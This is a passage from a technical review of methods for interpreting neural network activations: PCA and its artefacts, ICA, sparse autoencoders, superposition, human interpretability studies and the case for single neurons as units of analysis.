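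In trained networks, several principal components can explain nearly equal amounts of variance. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) examines small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. In one of the four architectures it compares, the first four principal components of a cluster of neurons each explain about 25 per cent of the variance. Together they explain nearly all of it, so the four-dimensional subspace is well determined, but the individual axes within it are not, and it would be unwise to assign a meaning to each one.

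### More features than dimensions

Principal components are perpendicular, so a layer with d neurons has at most d of them. If the layer represents more than d features, not every feature can have its own component.

The smallest example has three features in a plane. Let texture, edge and colour point 120 degrees apart, and let their strengths vary independently with variance 1. Adding up the three terms gives

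C = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ = 1.5 I

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The variance is 1.5 in every direction, so PCA has no reason to choose one over another. Whichever direction it returns will be mixed. The texture direction has a cosine of 1 with texture and −0.5 with each of the others. The direction perpendicular to texture has cosines of 0, 0.87 and −0.87. A direction in the plane can be perpendicular to one of the three features but never to two.

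If texture has variance 2 and the others keep variance 1, directions no longer tie for the greatest variance. PC1 is then the texture direction and accounts for 62.5 per cent of the variance, but each unit of edge or colour still lowers the PC1 score by 0.5. PC2 contrasts edge with colour.

The data may contain structure that C does not capture. If each image has only one of the three features, its activation vector lies on one of three rays from the origin. The rays would be obvious in a plot of the points. But if the three features are equally common and equally strong, C is still a multiple of the identity, so PCA cannot find the rays. The superposition hypothesis holds that real layers also represent more features than they have dimensions.

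### Waves from smooth data

Unlike the data in the examples so far, some data has a natural order in time, in space or along a scale. PCA can produce wave-shaped components from such data even if nothing in it oscillates.

In population genetics, for example, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his co-workers used PCA to map human genetic variation across continents, and interpreted the gradients and waves on the maps as signs of particular migrations. A 2008 analysis found that these patterns resemble mathematical artefacts that PCA produces when applied to spatial data. If people who live near one another tend to be genetically similar, such waves can appear without any specific migration.

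Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the case of a random walk, where each position is the previous position plus a random step. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are almost perpendicular. The dot product of the positions at times s and t is then close to the number of steps they have in common, which is the smaller of s and t. The scores on the principal components depend only on the table of these dot products after centring. The steps are random, but the table is nearly the same for every walk, and so are the scores. For a walk of n steps, the score on component k at time t is proportional to

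cos(πkt/n)

and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). That is 61 per cent for PC1 and 15 per cent for PC2, and the first 12 components together have about 95 per cent.

During the walk, the PC1 score moves from one extreme to the other, while the PC2 score moves from one extreme to the other and back. Plotted against each other, the scores trace a smooth arc that makes the walk look directed. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

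Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein were interested in plots of a network's weights during training, which often show such arcs. The same calculation applies to activations recorded in sequence. *the purposeful drunkard*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes plots of activations from successive layers in which one component grows with depth while another peaks in the middle layers. The essay reports that people have interpreted these as two distinct behaviours, although a random walk gives a similar picture. Misinterpretation is a risk with the residual stream because each layer adds a vector to a running sum.

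One reply to the essay cautions against dismissing every arc as meaningless, because if a process does develop in stages, the turning point on PC2 tends to fall near the middle of that development. Another reply proposes a permutation test, in which a researcher shuffles the data many times and checks whether the original eigenvalues are larger than those of the shuffled data. But shuffling destroys the smoothness along with any other structure, so an ordinary random walk would pass the test. A better comparison would be with random data as smooth as the real data.

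Dyer and Kording discuss similar findings by the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn, who named the effect phantom oscillations. These oscillations arise from signals that are merely smooth, and also from signals whose start time varies slightly.

### Neutrons on a helix

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, considered whether their own components were artefacts of this kind. They trained networks on data from 3,363 nuclei to predict properties such as binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. Each network learned a vector for every proton number and every neutron number. In the first three principal components, these vectors formed a helix, with the numbers in order along its axis. Because the numbers have a natural order, PCA could produce waves here by itself.

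As a first check, they kept only the first k components of the activations, set the others to zero, and ran the result through the rest of the network. A fairly small number of components preserved most of the original accuracy. This is weak evidence against an artefact, because the first 12 components of a long random walk contain 95 per cent of its variance. Those components would also reconstruct the original vectors well, and a network given the reconstruction would probably do well too.

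Their other argument is that the networks' components don't follow the pattern of phantom oscillations, in which each component has its own frequency and slower waves explain more variance. The third component of the proton vectors separated even numbers from odd ones. This alternation is the fastest wave possible on whole numbers, so smoothness alone would have put it last. It also has a physical explanation, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs and many properties of a nucleus depend on whether their numbers are even. The helix doesn't fit the phantom pattern either, since two of its components must oscillate at the same frequency.

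The helix appeared only in networks that had learned to predict binding energy, and the split between even and odd numbers was clearest in networks that predicted how much energy it takes to remove particles from a nucleus. If the order of the numbers were enough to produce these shapes, they should have appeared whatever the network predicted. Kitouni and colleagues also fitted a helix to the vectors, using the most helix-like part of the plot. Lengthening the helix shifted the predictions by a constant amount, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in them. Selection partly explains how well the helix fits, but changing a plotting artefact would not affect the predictions in this way.

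They then compared components of the last hidden layer with terms from established theories of the nucleus. The first component resembled the term for a nucleus's overall size, the seventh resembled the term for pairing, and the fifth had a staircase pattern similar to the one nuclear shell theory predicts. With many components and many terms, some resemblances will occur by chance, but a chance match is less likely for a shape as unusual as a staircase.

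### When the waves are real

Waves do sometimes reflect what a network has learned. In plots of language models' activations, the months of the year form a circle and historical years lie along a curved line. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces these shapes to the models' training text. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mostly on how far apart they are in the calendar. If it depended only on this distance, the eigenvectors of the twelve months' co-occurrence table would be sines and cosines.

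Karkada and colleagues proved that simple models, which learn one vector per word from such co-occurrences, then have principal components of the form

cos(πx), sin(πx), cos(2πx), sin(2πx), …

where x runs from −1 to 1 over the year. The first pair completes one cycle a year, the next pair two, and the variance falls as the frequency rises. The prediction agreed well with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with the internal activations of large language models.

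The circle evidently does not depend on the months' names appearing near each other. It remained when the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months, because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and a handful of such words was enough to recover the months' order.

Even so, the individual components are hard to name. Each cosine has the same variance as the matching sine, so the circle can be rotated freely, and PC1 could equally run from January to July or from April to October. The faster waves are a by-product of how gradually co-occurrence declines with distance, so a component with three cycles a year need not represent anything that happens every four months. Combined with the slower waves, it does help locate a month or a year more precisely, so the components carry this information jointly.

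### A few very large coordinates

Variance depends on scale, so a few neurons or coordinates with very large values can almost entirely determine the first components. This happens in many language models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a handful of coordinates that reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size at a single position in the text. Their values are almost the same whatever the text is about.

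A value that never changes might seem harmless, since PCA subtracts the mean. The trouble is that the coordinate is large at one position and ordinary everywhere else. Suppose that it takes the value m at a fraction p of positions and roughly zero at the rest. Its variance is

p(1 − p)m²

If the typical coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and m is 1,000 at one position in every 128, this variance is about 7,750. The variances of 768 ordinary coordinates add up to only 768, so the single coordinate would account for about 91 per cent of the layer's total variance. PC1 would then indicate little more than whether a word came first in the text.

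Measurements on GPT-2 show much the same pattern. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that PC1 explained 96.66 per cent of the variance across all positions in texts of up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Leaving out the first position reduced this to 3.89 per cent. A researcher who relied on explained variance would have concluded that GPT-2's activations are practically one-dimensional. In Pythia-160M, another small model, leaving out the first position only reduced PC1's share from 92.41 to 88.16 per cent, so something else must dominate the variance there.

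Models differ a good deal in this respect. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were between 30 and 40. In models with very large values, one or two components explained 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the affected layers, while the other models needed hundreds. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the concentration as moderate. The most variable coordinate had about 9 per cent of the variance on average, and between 1 and 17 per cent in individual models. PC1 always explains at least as much variance as the most variable coordinate, and often much more.

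The dominant variable can also be word frequency. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) discusses evidence that extreme coordinates in a language model's hidden layers grow with a word's frequency. A principal component that follows these coordinates would sort words by how common they are, which is a nuisance to someone looking for topics. But the paper argues that models benefit from these coordinates, which push them towards predicting common words, so the component would still reflect something the network uses.

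Scale can even change without any change in what the network computes. In a layer of ReLU neurons, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. If texture and edge each have their own neuron, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.1, rescaling the edge neuron this way raises its variance to 9 and the covariance to 0.3. PC1 then moves from 45 degrees to about 2 degrees from the edge axis. So two networks that behave identically can have quite different principal components.

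Researchers can rescale every coordinate to the same variance, scale every activation vector to length one, cap extreme values, or leave out the first position. These choices are all reasonable, but they give different components. Equalising the variances can also create new ties, because PCA separates uncorrelated features by their differences in variance.

### Using more than the covariance matrix

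When PCA cannot distinguish between directions, other properties of the data may still do so. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovered all the tuning dimensions that Dey and colleagues were looking for in 2020. It first whitens the activations, dividing the scores on each principal component by their standard deviation so that the variance is 1 in every direction. This step uses all the information in C, and ICA then has only to find a rotation.

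Whitening can make the overlapping directions of independent features perpendicular. In the example with 60 degrees between texture and edge, the texture direction has scores of 0.87 and 0.5 on the two components, whose standard deviations are √1.5 and √0.5. Dividing each score by its component's standard deviation gives (0.71, 0.71). The edge direction, with scores of 0.87 and −0.5, becomes (0.71, −0.71). These two directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees would line them up with the features.

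ICA finds that rotation by looking for directions along which the scores are as far from Gaussian as possible. One simple measure of this is the average fourth power of the scores, which is 3 for a Gaussian variable with variance 1. Suppose texture is present at a fixed strength in one image out of ten and absent from the rest, and the same is true of edge, independently. The average fourth power is then about 8.1 along either feature but only 5.6 halfway between them, because adding independent quantities makes the result more Gaussian. The variance is 1 in all these directions, so PCA could not distinguish them. Liu and Han use a different function of the scores, but the principle is the same.

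ICA fails if the features' strengths are Gaussian. After whitening, two independent Gaussian features form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Barez and colleagues list this "Gaussian blindness" among ICA's weaknesses. But features that are absent from most inputs are far from Gaussian, and many researchers expect neural network features to be like this.

Varimax is an older way to rotate components. *Deciphering Authentic Nociceptive Thalamic Responses in Rats*, a study of brain recordings, describes it as maximising the sum of the variances of the squared loadings, which are the weights that make up each component. Two components with weights (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have squared weights of 0.5 throughout, so the variance of the squares is zero. Rotating them to (1, 0) and (0, 1) makes this variance as large as possible. Varimax on the weights thus favours directions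 that involve few neurons, which is sensible only if the features also involve few neurons. Varimax can also be applied to the whitened scores. For scores with mean zero and variance 1, the variance of the squares is the average fourth power minus one, so the rotation that maximises it is the one sought by the simple version of ICA above.

Both methods replace PCA's assumptions with others that may not hold. ICA assumes that the features are independent, so it goes wrong when they are correlated. If texture and edge are perpendicular with a covariance of 0.5, whitening pushes them 120 degrees apart, and no perpendicular pair of axes can match both. Extreme values are also strongly non-Gaussian, so the very large coordinates in language model activations can disturb ICA as they disturb PCA. Liu and Han first scale every activation vector to length one. Classical ICA also returns no more directions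 than the layer has dimensions, so it could find at most two of the three spokes in a plane.

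## The case for many sparse directions

To find all three spokes in a plane, a method needs more directions than the plane has dimensions. Such a set of directions is called overcomplete. Many researchers, especially those who study language models, accept the superposition hypothesis and think real layers need an overcomplete set too. They think superposition explains why neurons and principal components both look mixed. They also expect each feature to be absent from most inputs, so they describe each activation vector as a sum of only a few directions. This approach is called dictionary learning, and the set of directions is the dictionary.

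### Room for extra features

A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. But two directions picked at random in that space typically have a dot product of about 1/√512, or 0.04, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Features stored along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, so when one is active, many others get a small false score. If only a few features are active at once, these errors stay small, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of them.

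Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, support the idea with a result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal from a small number of measurements. Suppose that a layer of M neurons represents N features and that at most K of them are active for any input. One can then recover their strengths with high probability if M is larger than a constant times

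K log(N/K)

For 10,000 features, this expression is about 69 when 10 are active at a time and about 2,300 when 1,000 are. The constant matters in practice, but a layer of several hundred neurons could plausibly hold 10,000 features in the first case and not in the second. The guarantee assumes that the feature directions are known, whereas someone studying a trained network has to find them too.

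### A toy model

Geometry shows that such an arrangement is possible, not that training would produce it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with small networks and artificial data for which they had chosen the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n feature strengths. A strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n strengths into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then reconstruct them:

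h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. One option is W = (1, 0), which keeps the first feature and drops the second, so the bias can only fill in the second feature's average. The other is W = (1, −1), which puts the features in opposite directions on the same line, so h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is active, h is positive and the outputs, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), are x₁ and 0, which match the inputs exactly. The reconstruction is also exact if only the second feature is active. If both are active, they partly cancel and the reconstruction is wrong.

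If the features are equally important and each is active with probability p = 1 − S, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4 when a feature is dropped and p²/3 when the features share the line without a bias.

| Chance that each feature is active | Loss if one feature is dropped | Loss if both share the line |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 5% | 0.016 | 0.0008 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7. Without the ReLU, each active feature would produce an equal and opposite error in the other's output. Even with the best bias, the loss from sharing would be exactly twice the loss from dropping a feature, however rare the features were.

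Elhage and colleagues found the same contrast in larger networks. With 20 features and five dimensions, a version without the final ReLU always kept the five most important features, much as PCA keeps the leading components. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, along directions that were no longer perpendicular. At first it placed them in opposite pairs, and later in other regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. To describe this packing, Elhage and colleagues calculate the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

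Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one. A feature with a dimension to itself has a value of 1, and a member of an opposite pair has 1/2. For the three spokes at 120 degrees, each feature gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension.

They also tried a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which makes each of the layer's axes a neuron in the usual sense. In networks with ten features and five neurons, many neurons represented a single feature when the features were dense. As sparsity rose, more neurons represented several features each. Some networks contained both kinds of neuron, so the toy model accounts for both.

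Principal components are still relevant. One experiment used six features in three pairs, with both features in a pair always active together. When the pairs were rarely active, the network gave each of the six features its own direction, arranged as a hexagon. As the pairs became active more often, the two directions in each pair moved together until the network represented only the sum of the two features, (a + b)/√2, which is the pair's first principal component. A component that mixes two features can therefore be what the network represents, because the network had no room to keep them apart.

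A further experiment used two larger groups of features, where features in the same group tended to occur together. Features within a group ended up almost perpendicular, and most of the overlap was between groups. If real networks arrange features this way, PCA on a narrow set of inputs, such as photographs of animals, might be sound even where PCA on all photographs is not.

The designers of the toy networks chose the number of features and required the networks to reconstruct all of them, whereas an image classifier only has to keep what helps it classify. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

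### How to fit sparse directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reconstruct another network's activation vectors:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z + b_out

The list z is usually several times as long as h. Each column of W_out is a direction in the dictionary, and the corresponding entry of z is its strength for the given input. Training minimises the average of

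‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises the total strength of the active directions. A larger λ leaves fewer directions active. Counting the active directions would be a more direct penalty, but the count does not change when a strength changes slightly, so gradient descent could not use it. As Barez and colleagues explain, researchers usually fix the length of each column at one. Otherwise the SAE could cut the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every column, with no gain in sparsity.

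The directions of the three spokes in a plane add up to zero, so strengths of (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) for texture, edge and colour give the same activation vector. Both reconstruct it perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so an SAE that minimises the loss will assign strength only to texture. This reading depends on the assumption that features are rare. If the image contained all three features, it would be wrong, and the error could not be detected from the activation vector.

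The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths. For a single direction with true strength a, the loss for an estimate z is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero, with no penalty on size.

NMF takes a different route to sparsity. It puts the activation vectors of n inputs in the rows of a table A and looks for two smaller tables that minimise

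‖A − ZDᵀ‖ with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

The k columns of D are the directions, and Z holds their strengths for each input. The objective has no term that penalises strength, but many entries of Z and D are close to zero in practice because the directions can only add to one another. The method needs activations that are never negative, such as the outputs of ReLU neurons. k can be smaller than the number of neurons, so the directions may be sparse without being overcomplete.

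Neither constraint guarantees a readable result. NMF failed on Dey and colleagues' Gabor filters, perhaps because the filters' properties vary continuously, whereas NMF is designed to find parts that are present or absent.

### Tests with people

If the view is right, people should find sparse directions easier to understand than neurons or principal components. The most direct comparison with something close to PCA uses word vectors computed from how often words occur together. In a word intrusion test, a person sees several words that belong to one direction and one that does not, and has to pick the one that does not belong. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which people's precision was 46.33 per cent for directions from SVD and 92.33 per cent for sparse, non-negative directions. The two sets predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, so the sparse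 directions were much easier to read but not clearly more informative. The result may not hold for the layers of a neural network, because their activations are not word counts.

For image networks, the largest test is by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, of whom 392 completed them successfully. The first two experiments used the image classifier ResNet50 and the third used VGG16, with 80 neurons from each network.

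In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction, nine contrasting images, and two new images in the middle. The participant had to choose the new image that shared a pattern with the first nine, so guessing would be right half the time. Each participant saw trials for only neurons or only NMF directions.

Colin and colleagues fitted a matching direction for every neuron. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, ran NMF with k = 10 on the whole layer's activations for those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. They then ranked images by this direction instead of by the neuron.

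In the first experiment, participants chose correctly in 83.5 per cent of trials with NMF directions and 78.8 per cent with neurons. But they could often choose correctly without noticing which pattern mattered. If the nine strongly activating images all showed fish and the contrasting images showed monkeys, a participant could pick the new image without a monkey. For the second experiment, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images from the same object categories as the strongly activating ones, or from the closest broader categories they could find.

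| Experiment | Network | NMF directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, categories not matched | ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Second, categories matched | ResNet50 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Third, categories matched | VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

With the categories matched, the advantage of the NMF directions grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points, when it should have shrunk if the shortcut had produced it. But Colin and colleagues looked through the trials by hand and judged that this control had only partly worked. They also found that NMF directions were easier to recognise in deeper layers, a trend that was not significant for neurons. Deeper layers tend to respond to whole objects, so the remaining shortcut could explain some of the trend for NMF directions.

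These results show that a combination of neurons can be easier to recognise than a single neuron, even when both come from nearly the same images. The experiments did not test a dictionary for a whole layer, because each direction came from the top images of one neuron. The dictionaries were also not overcomplete, with only ten directions per fit. The experiments did not include PCA, so they do not show whether people would recognise sparse directions more easily than principal components.

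An earlier comparison included PCA but used an automatic score instead of human judgments. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored each direction by the average similarity of the five images that ranked highest on it. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing the activations the images produce in another trained network. On early layers, this measure agreed moderately well with choices people had made in a previous study, so they applied it to an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10.

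They compared the layer's 256 neurons with directions from PCA, ICA, NMF, an SAE and K-means. K-means sorts the activation vectors into K groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction, so it describes each input with one direction, the sparsest code possible. It scored higher than every other method, including PCA. The SAE's directions also scored higher than the neurons.

This result favours sparse descriptions, with some reservations. The score covers only the top five images, so it tests only one end of each principal component. K-means may also have an advantage because it groups images by their activations, and the similarity measure uses activations too, although from a different network. Klindt and colleagues found that K-means directions also scored higher than neurons in untrained networks, so some of the advantage must come from the photographs and the architecture rather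 than from learning.

### Splitting an edge from its texture

Early layers of InceptionV1 offer a more concrete test because researchers have already catalogued their neurons by hand. One well-studied family is the curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves facing a particular way, but for some orientations no neuron responds. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the set of neurons they covered. Gorton then tested the curve features on artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some SAE directions closely matched known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that no neuron had covered.

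The layer thus distinguishes curves that no single neuron singles out, and examining its neurons one by one would have missed this. The test also avoids some of the guesswork of interpreting photographs, because the stimuli were artificial. When an edge is drawn at a known angle on a plain background, there is no fur or other texture that could explain the response.

Another neuron in the same layer responds to boundaries, but more strongly when there is fur on one side. The SAE split it into a direction for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur, both responding to boundaries of the same orientation. It did not produce a direction for fur alone, so whether the second direction counts as mixed or clean depends on whether "furry boundary" is a single feature or a combination of two.

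A third neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three directions, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this last direction was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a larger λ. As λ increased, the maximum strength of the double-curve direction fell and those of the two single-curve directions rose. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that whether the layer appears to represent double curves depends partly on λ, which the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples, not a systematic count of how many directions are readable.

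### Readable directions without a large dictionary

SAEs take a lot of computation to train. Liu and Han cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for one family of language models, which took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. They asked how much readable structure ICA could find without a large dictionary. To test this, they fitted ICA to a million activation vectors from each layer of three language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

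Liu and Han used excess kurtosis to measure how far a direction's scores are from Gaussian. This is the average fourth power of the scores, after they are centred and rescaled to variance 1, minus the Gaussian value of 3. It rises as a feature becomes rarer. For a feature present at a fixed strength, it is about 5 if the feature appears in one input out of ten and about 995 if it appears in one out of a thousand.

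In all three models, random directions had an excess kurtosis close to zero. Directions from public SAEs had higher values, although SAE training does not optimise for kurtosis. ICA directions had the highest values. This suggests that SAEs and ICA partly select for the same property, which PCA does not use.

Liu and Han then chose 150 ICA components at random, 50 from each model, and tried to label them. They gave a usable label to 142 and were highly confident about 127. Besides looking at the highest-scoring words, an annotator tested each component with sentences that should produce a strong score if the label was right, and similar sentences that should not. A component in GPT-2 Small labeled "after" scored −22.7 on that word in "The puppy ran after the ball" and only +1.5 on "through" when "through" replaced "after".

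This is stronger evidence than a list of examples, because a wrong label could fail the test. However, the audit covered only ICA components, so it doesn't show whether principal components would have done worse under the same procedure. Liu and Han report that ICA outperformed PCA in a separate test of how well directions detect known concepts.

Non-Gaussian directions may be easy to read partly because they respond to simple things. Liu and Han measured how much of the preceding text a component needed before it responded as it did to the full text. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A component that responds to a single word is easier to label from its top examples than one that depends on a whole paragraph. Liu and Han treat the link between kurtosis and context length as a correlation, and it does not show that the easily labelled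 components matter more to the model.

ICA succeeds even though it can return at most one direction per dimension, and Klindt and colleagues' K-means directions scored equally well whether there were 128, 256 or 512 of them. Both results support looking for directions that few inputs activate, but they offer much less support for the further claim that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

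### Unstable, split and absorbed directions

The most awkward finding for SAEs is that training two of them on the same activations from different random starting points can produce quite different dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the directions stay the same. Common, clear features usually recur, while rare ones vary a good deal. A direction that disappears when training is repeated is a poor candidate for something the network represents, even if people can name it well.

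Defenders of sparse directions can blame the SAE rather than the view itself. An SAE computes all its strengths in one step, with a matrix multiplication and a ReLU. In their 2025 paper, Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that this is too simple to recover the strengths as well as compressed sensing allows. They also cite evidence that a more complex encoder gives better recovery and more readable directions. Methods that search for the best strengths separately for each input avoid the restriction, but they are slow on large datasets, and the search for a dictionary can still produce different dictionaries. The defence is reasonable, but if it is right, many of the directions researchers now inspect may be artefacts of the fitting.

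Another problem is that the size of the dictionary affects what counts as a feature. A small SAE might have one direction for the word "bank". A larger one might split it into separate directions for investment banks and river banks, which would be an improvement, or into directions that only detect the word in particular settings. Barez and colleagues call this feature splitting. No dictionary size is obviously correct, although a researcher can choose one that suits the question.

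Absorption is a more serious problem. Suppose an SAE has one direction for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but sometimes only the second is, because it also represents the fact that the word begins with S. The first direction then appears to detect all words that begin with S but misses some of them.

This happens because of the penalty. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions a and b, and both have strength 1 on the word "short". Using both directions adds 2λ to the loss. A single direction (a + b)/√2 with strength √2 reconstructs the same vector and adds only 1.41λ. When one feature always accompanies another, an SAE can lower its loss by merging them. The merged direction has weights of (0.71, 0.71), the same as the first principal component of two correlated features with equal variance. Sparse methods remove some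 of the causes of mixing, but they can still mix features that occur together, and Gorton's furry boundary may be an example.

SAEs also leave part of each activation vector unexplained. In a poorly tuned SAE, between 10 and 50 per cent of the directions almost never become active. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat SAE directions as one approximate description of the activations, not as the network's true features, and to report how many of them reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different starting point. Some researchers have recently taken another approach, retraining the language model together with its SAE and forcing the SAE's directions to be perpendicular. This makes the description of each activation vector unique, but it also changes the network that researchers wanted to understand.

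### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, do not by themselves show that a layer has run out of dimensions, although people often start from that assumption when arguing for overcomplete dictionaries. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result that neurons can be polysemantic even when there are no more features than neurons. At least three arrangements would produce this polysemanticity.

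Features may be perpendicular and few enough to fit, but lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Consider a layer that helps to multiply two numbers, x and y. Since

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

it can use some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y, with ReLUs approximating the squares. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find neurons that respond to both and may call them polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions. If features rarely occur together, training also has little reason to move them onto separate neurons, because the cases where sharing causes errors are uncommon. Here a rotation of the axes is enough to recover the features. ICA might find it, and PCA might too if the variances differ, with no need for extra directions.

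A feature may also not correspond to a direction at all. If a direction means one thing at low strength and another at high strength, both a neuron and a sparse direction could seem to mix meanings, and a larger dictionary would not fix this.

Finally, a layer may use a code whose parts have no meaning of their own. For example, three on-off neurons can label eight unrelated objects in binary. Each neuron is then active for four objects that have nothing in common, and only the full pattern identifies an object. Training may seldom produce a code this tidy, but a network that has to memorise many arbitrary facts could use something similar.

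Evidence that directions are more readable than neurons does not settle which explanation is right. Colin and colleagues measured how concentrated their NMF directions were, on a scale from 0 (spread equally over all neurons) to 1 (a single neuron). The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, and they interpret the lower value as a sign of more superposition in ResNet50. But perpendicular features at an angle to the neuron axes would also give a low value. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. To establish superposition in a real layer, researchers would need to show that the layer represents more separately varying features than it has dimensions.

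## The case for individual neurons

Researchers can find a network's neurons without fitting anything. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives another reason to start with them: each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs, so individual neurons might be the meaningful variables that later layers use. Neuroscientists also study individual neurons, a tradition that Klindt and colleagues trace to the 1950s, when researchers found cells that fired reliably for dots on a contrasting background or for lines of a particular orientation. Many researchers came to regard neurons in artificial networks as too mixed to interpret, but several groups challenged that view in 2026.

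### Why the neuron axes might be special

Imagine a layer that only multiplies by weights and has no ReLU. If W₁ turns the input x into the layer's activations and W₂ turns those into the next layer's, the result is W₂W₁x. For any rotation R, this equals

(W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁x)

We could therefore rotate the activations, adjust the next layer's weights to match, and get exactly the same outputs. The neuron axes of such a layer would be arbitrary.

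Rotating the inputs to a ReLU and rotating its outputs back changes what the network computes, so the neuron directions are not interchangeable with other directions. Suppose two neurons have sums of (1, −1) before the ReLU, which turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the sums by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

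A researcher who runs PCA rotates only the description and leaves the network alone, so this causes no error. But it makes the computation harder to describe. Along the neuron axes, the ReLU acts on one number at a time. Along axes at 45 degrees, with coordinates u and v before the ReLU, the first coordinate afterwards is

u′ = [ReLU((u + v)/√2) − ReLU((v − u)/√2)]/√2

Each new coordinate depends on both old ones, and in a wide layer it could depend on thousands. The covariance matrix contains no information about where the ReLU acts.

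This shows which axes matter to the layer's arithmetic, but a person may want to read other quantities. The multiplying layer in the previous section uses neurons for x + y and x − y, whereas a person would name x and y. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) say only that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with its axes.

Many recent language models use gated neurons. If r is the vector that a neuron reads from the residual stream, its activation is

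a = SiLU(g · r) × (u · r)

where g and u are now two learned lists of weights and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector of its own. The activation can be positive or negative, and researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. Like a principal component, a gated neuron has two ends to interpret.

### Random directions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) questioned the practice of reading single neurons. Szegedy and his colleagues collected the images that scored highest on a neuron, did the same for random directions in the same layer, and compared the two sets by eye. The images for random directions seemed to share a theme just as readily, and the paper concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole, not in individual neurons.

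David Bau, Bolei Zhou and others replaced inspection by eye with a count in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled images in which people had labelled the regions that showed particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron in a convolutional layer, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 per cent, and compared them with the labelled regions for each concept:

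IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

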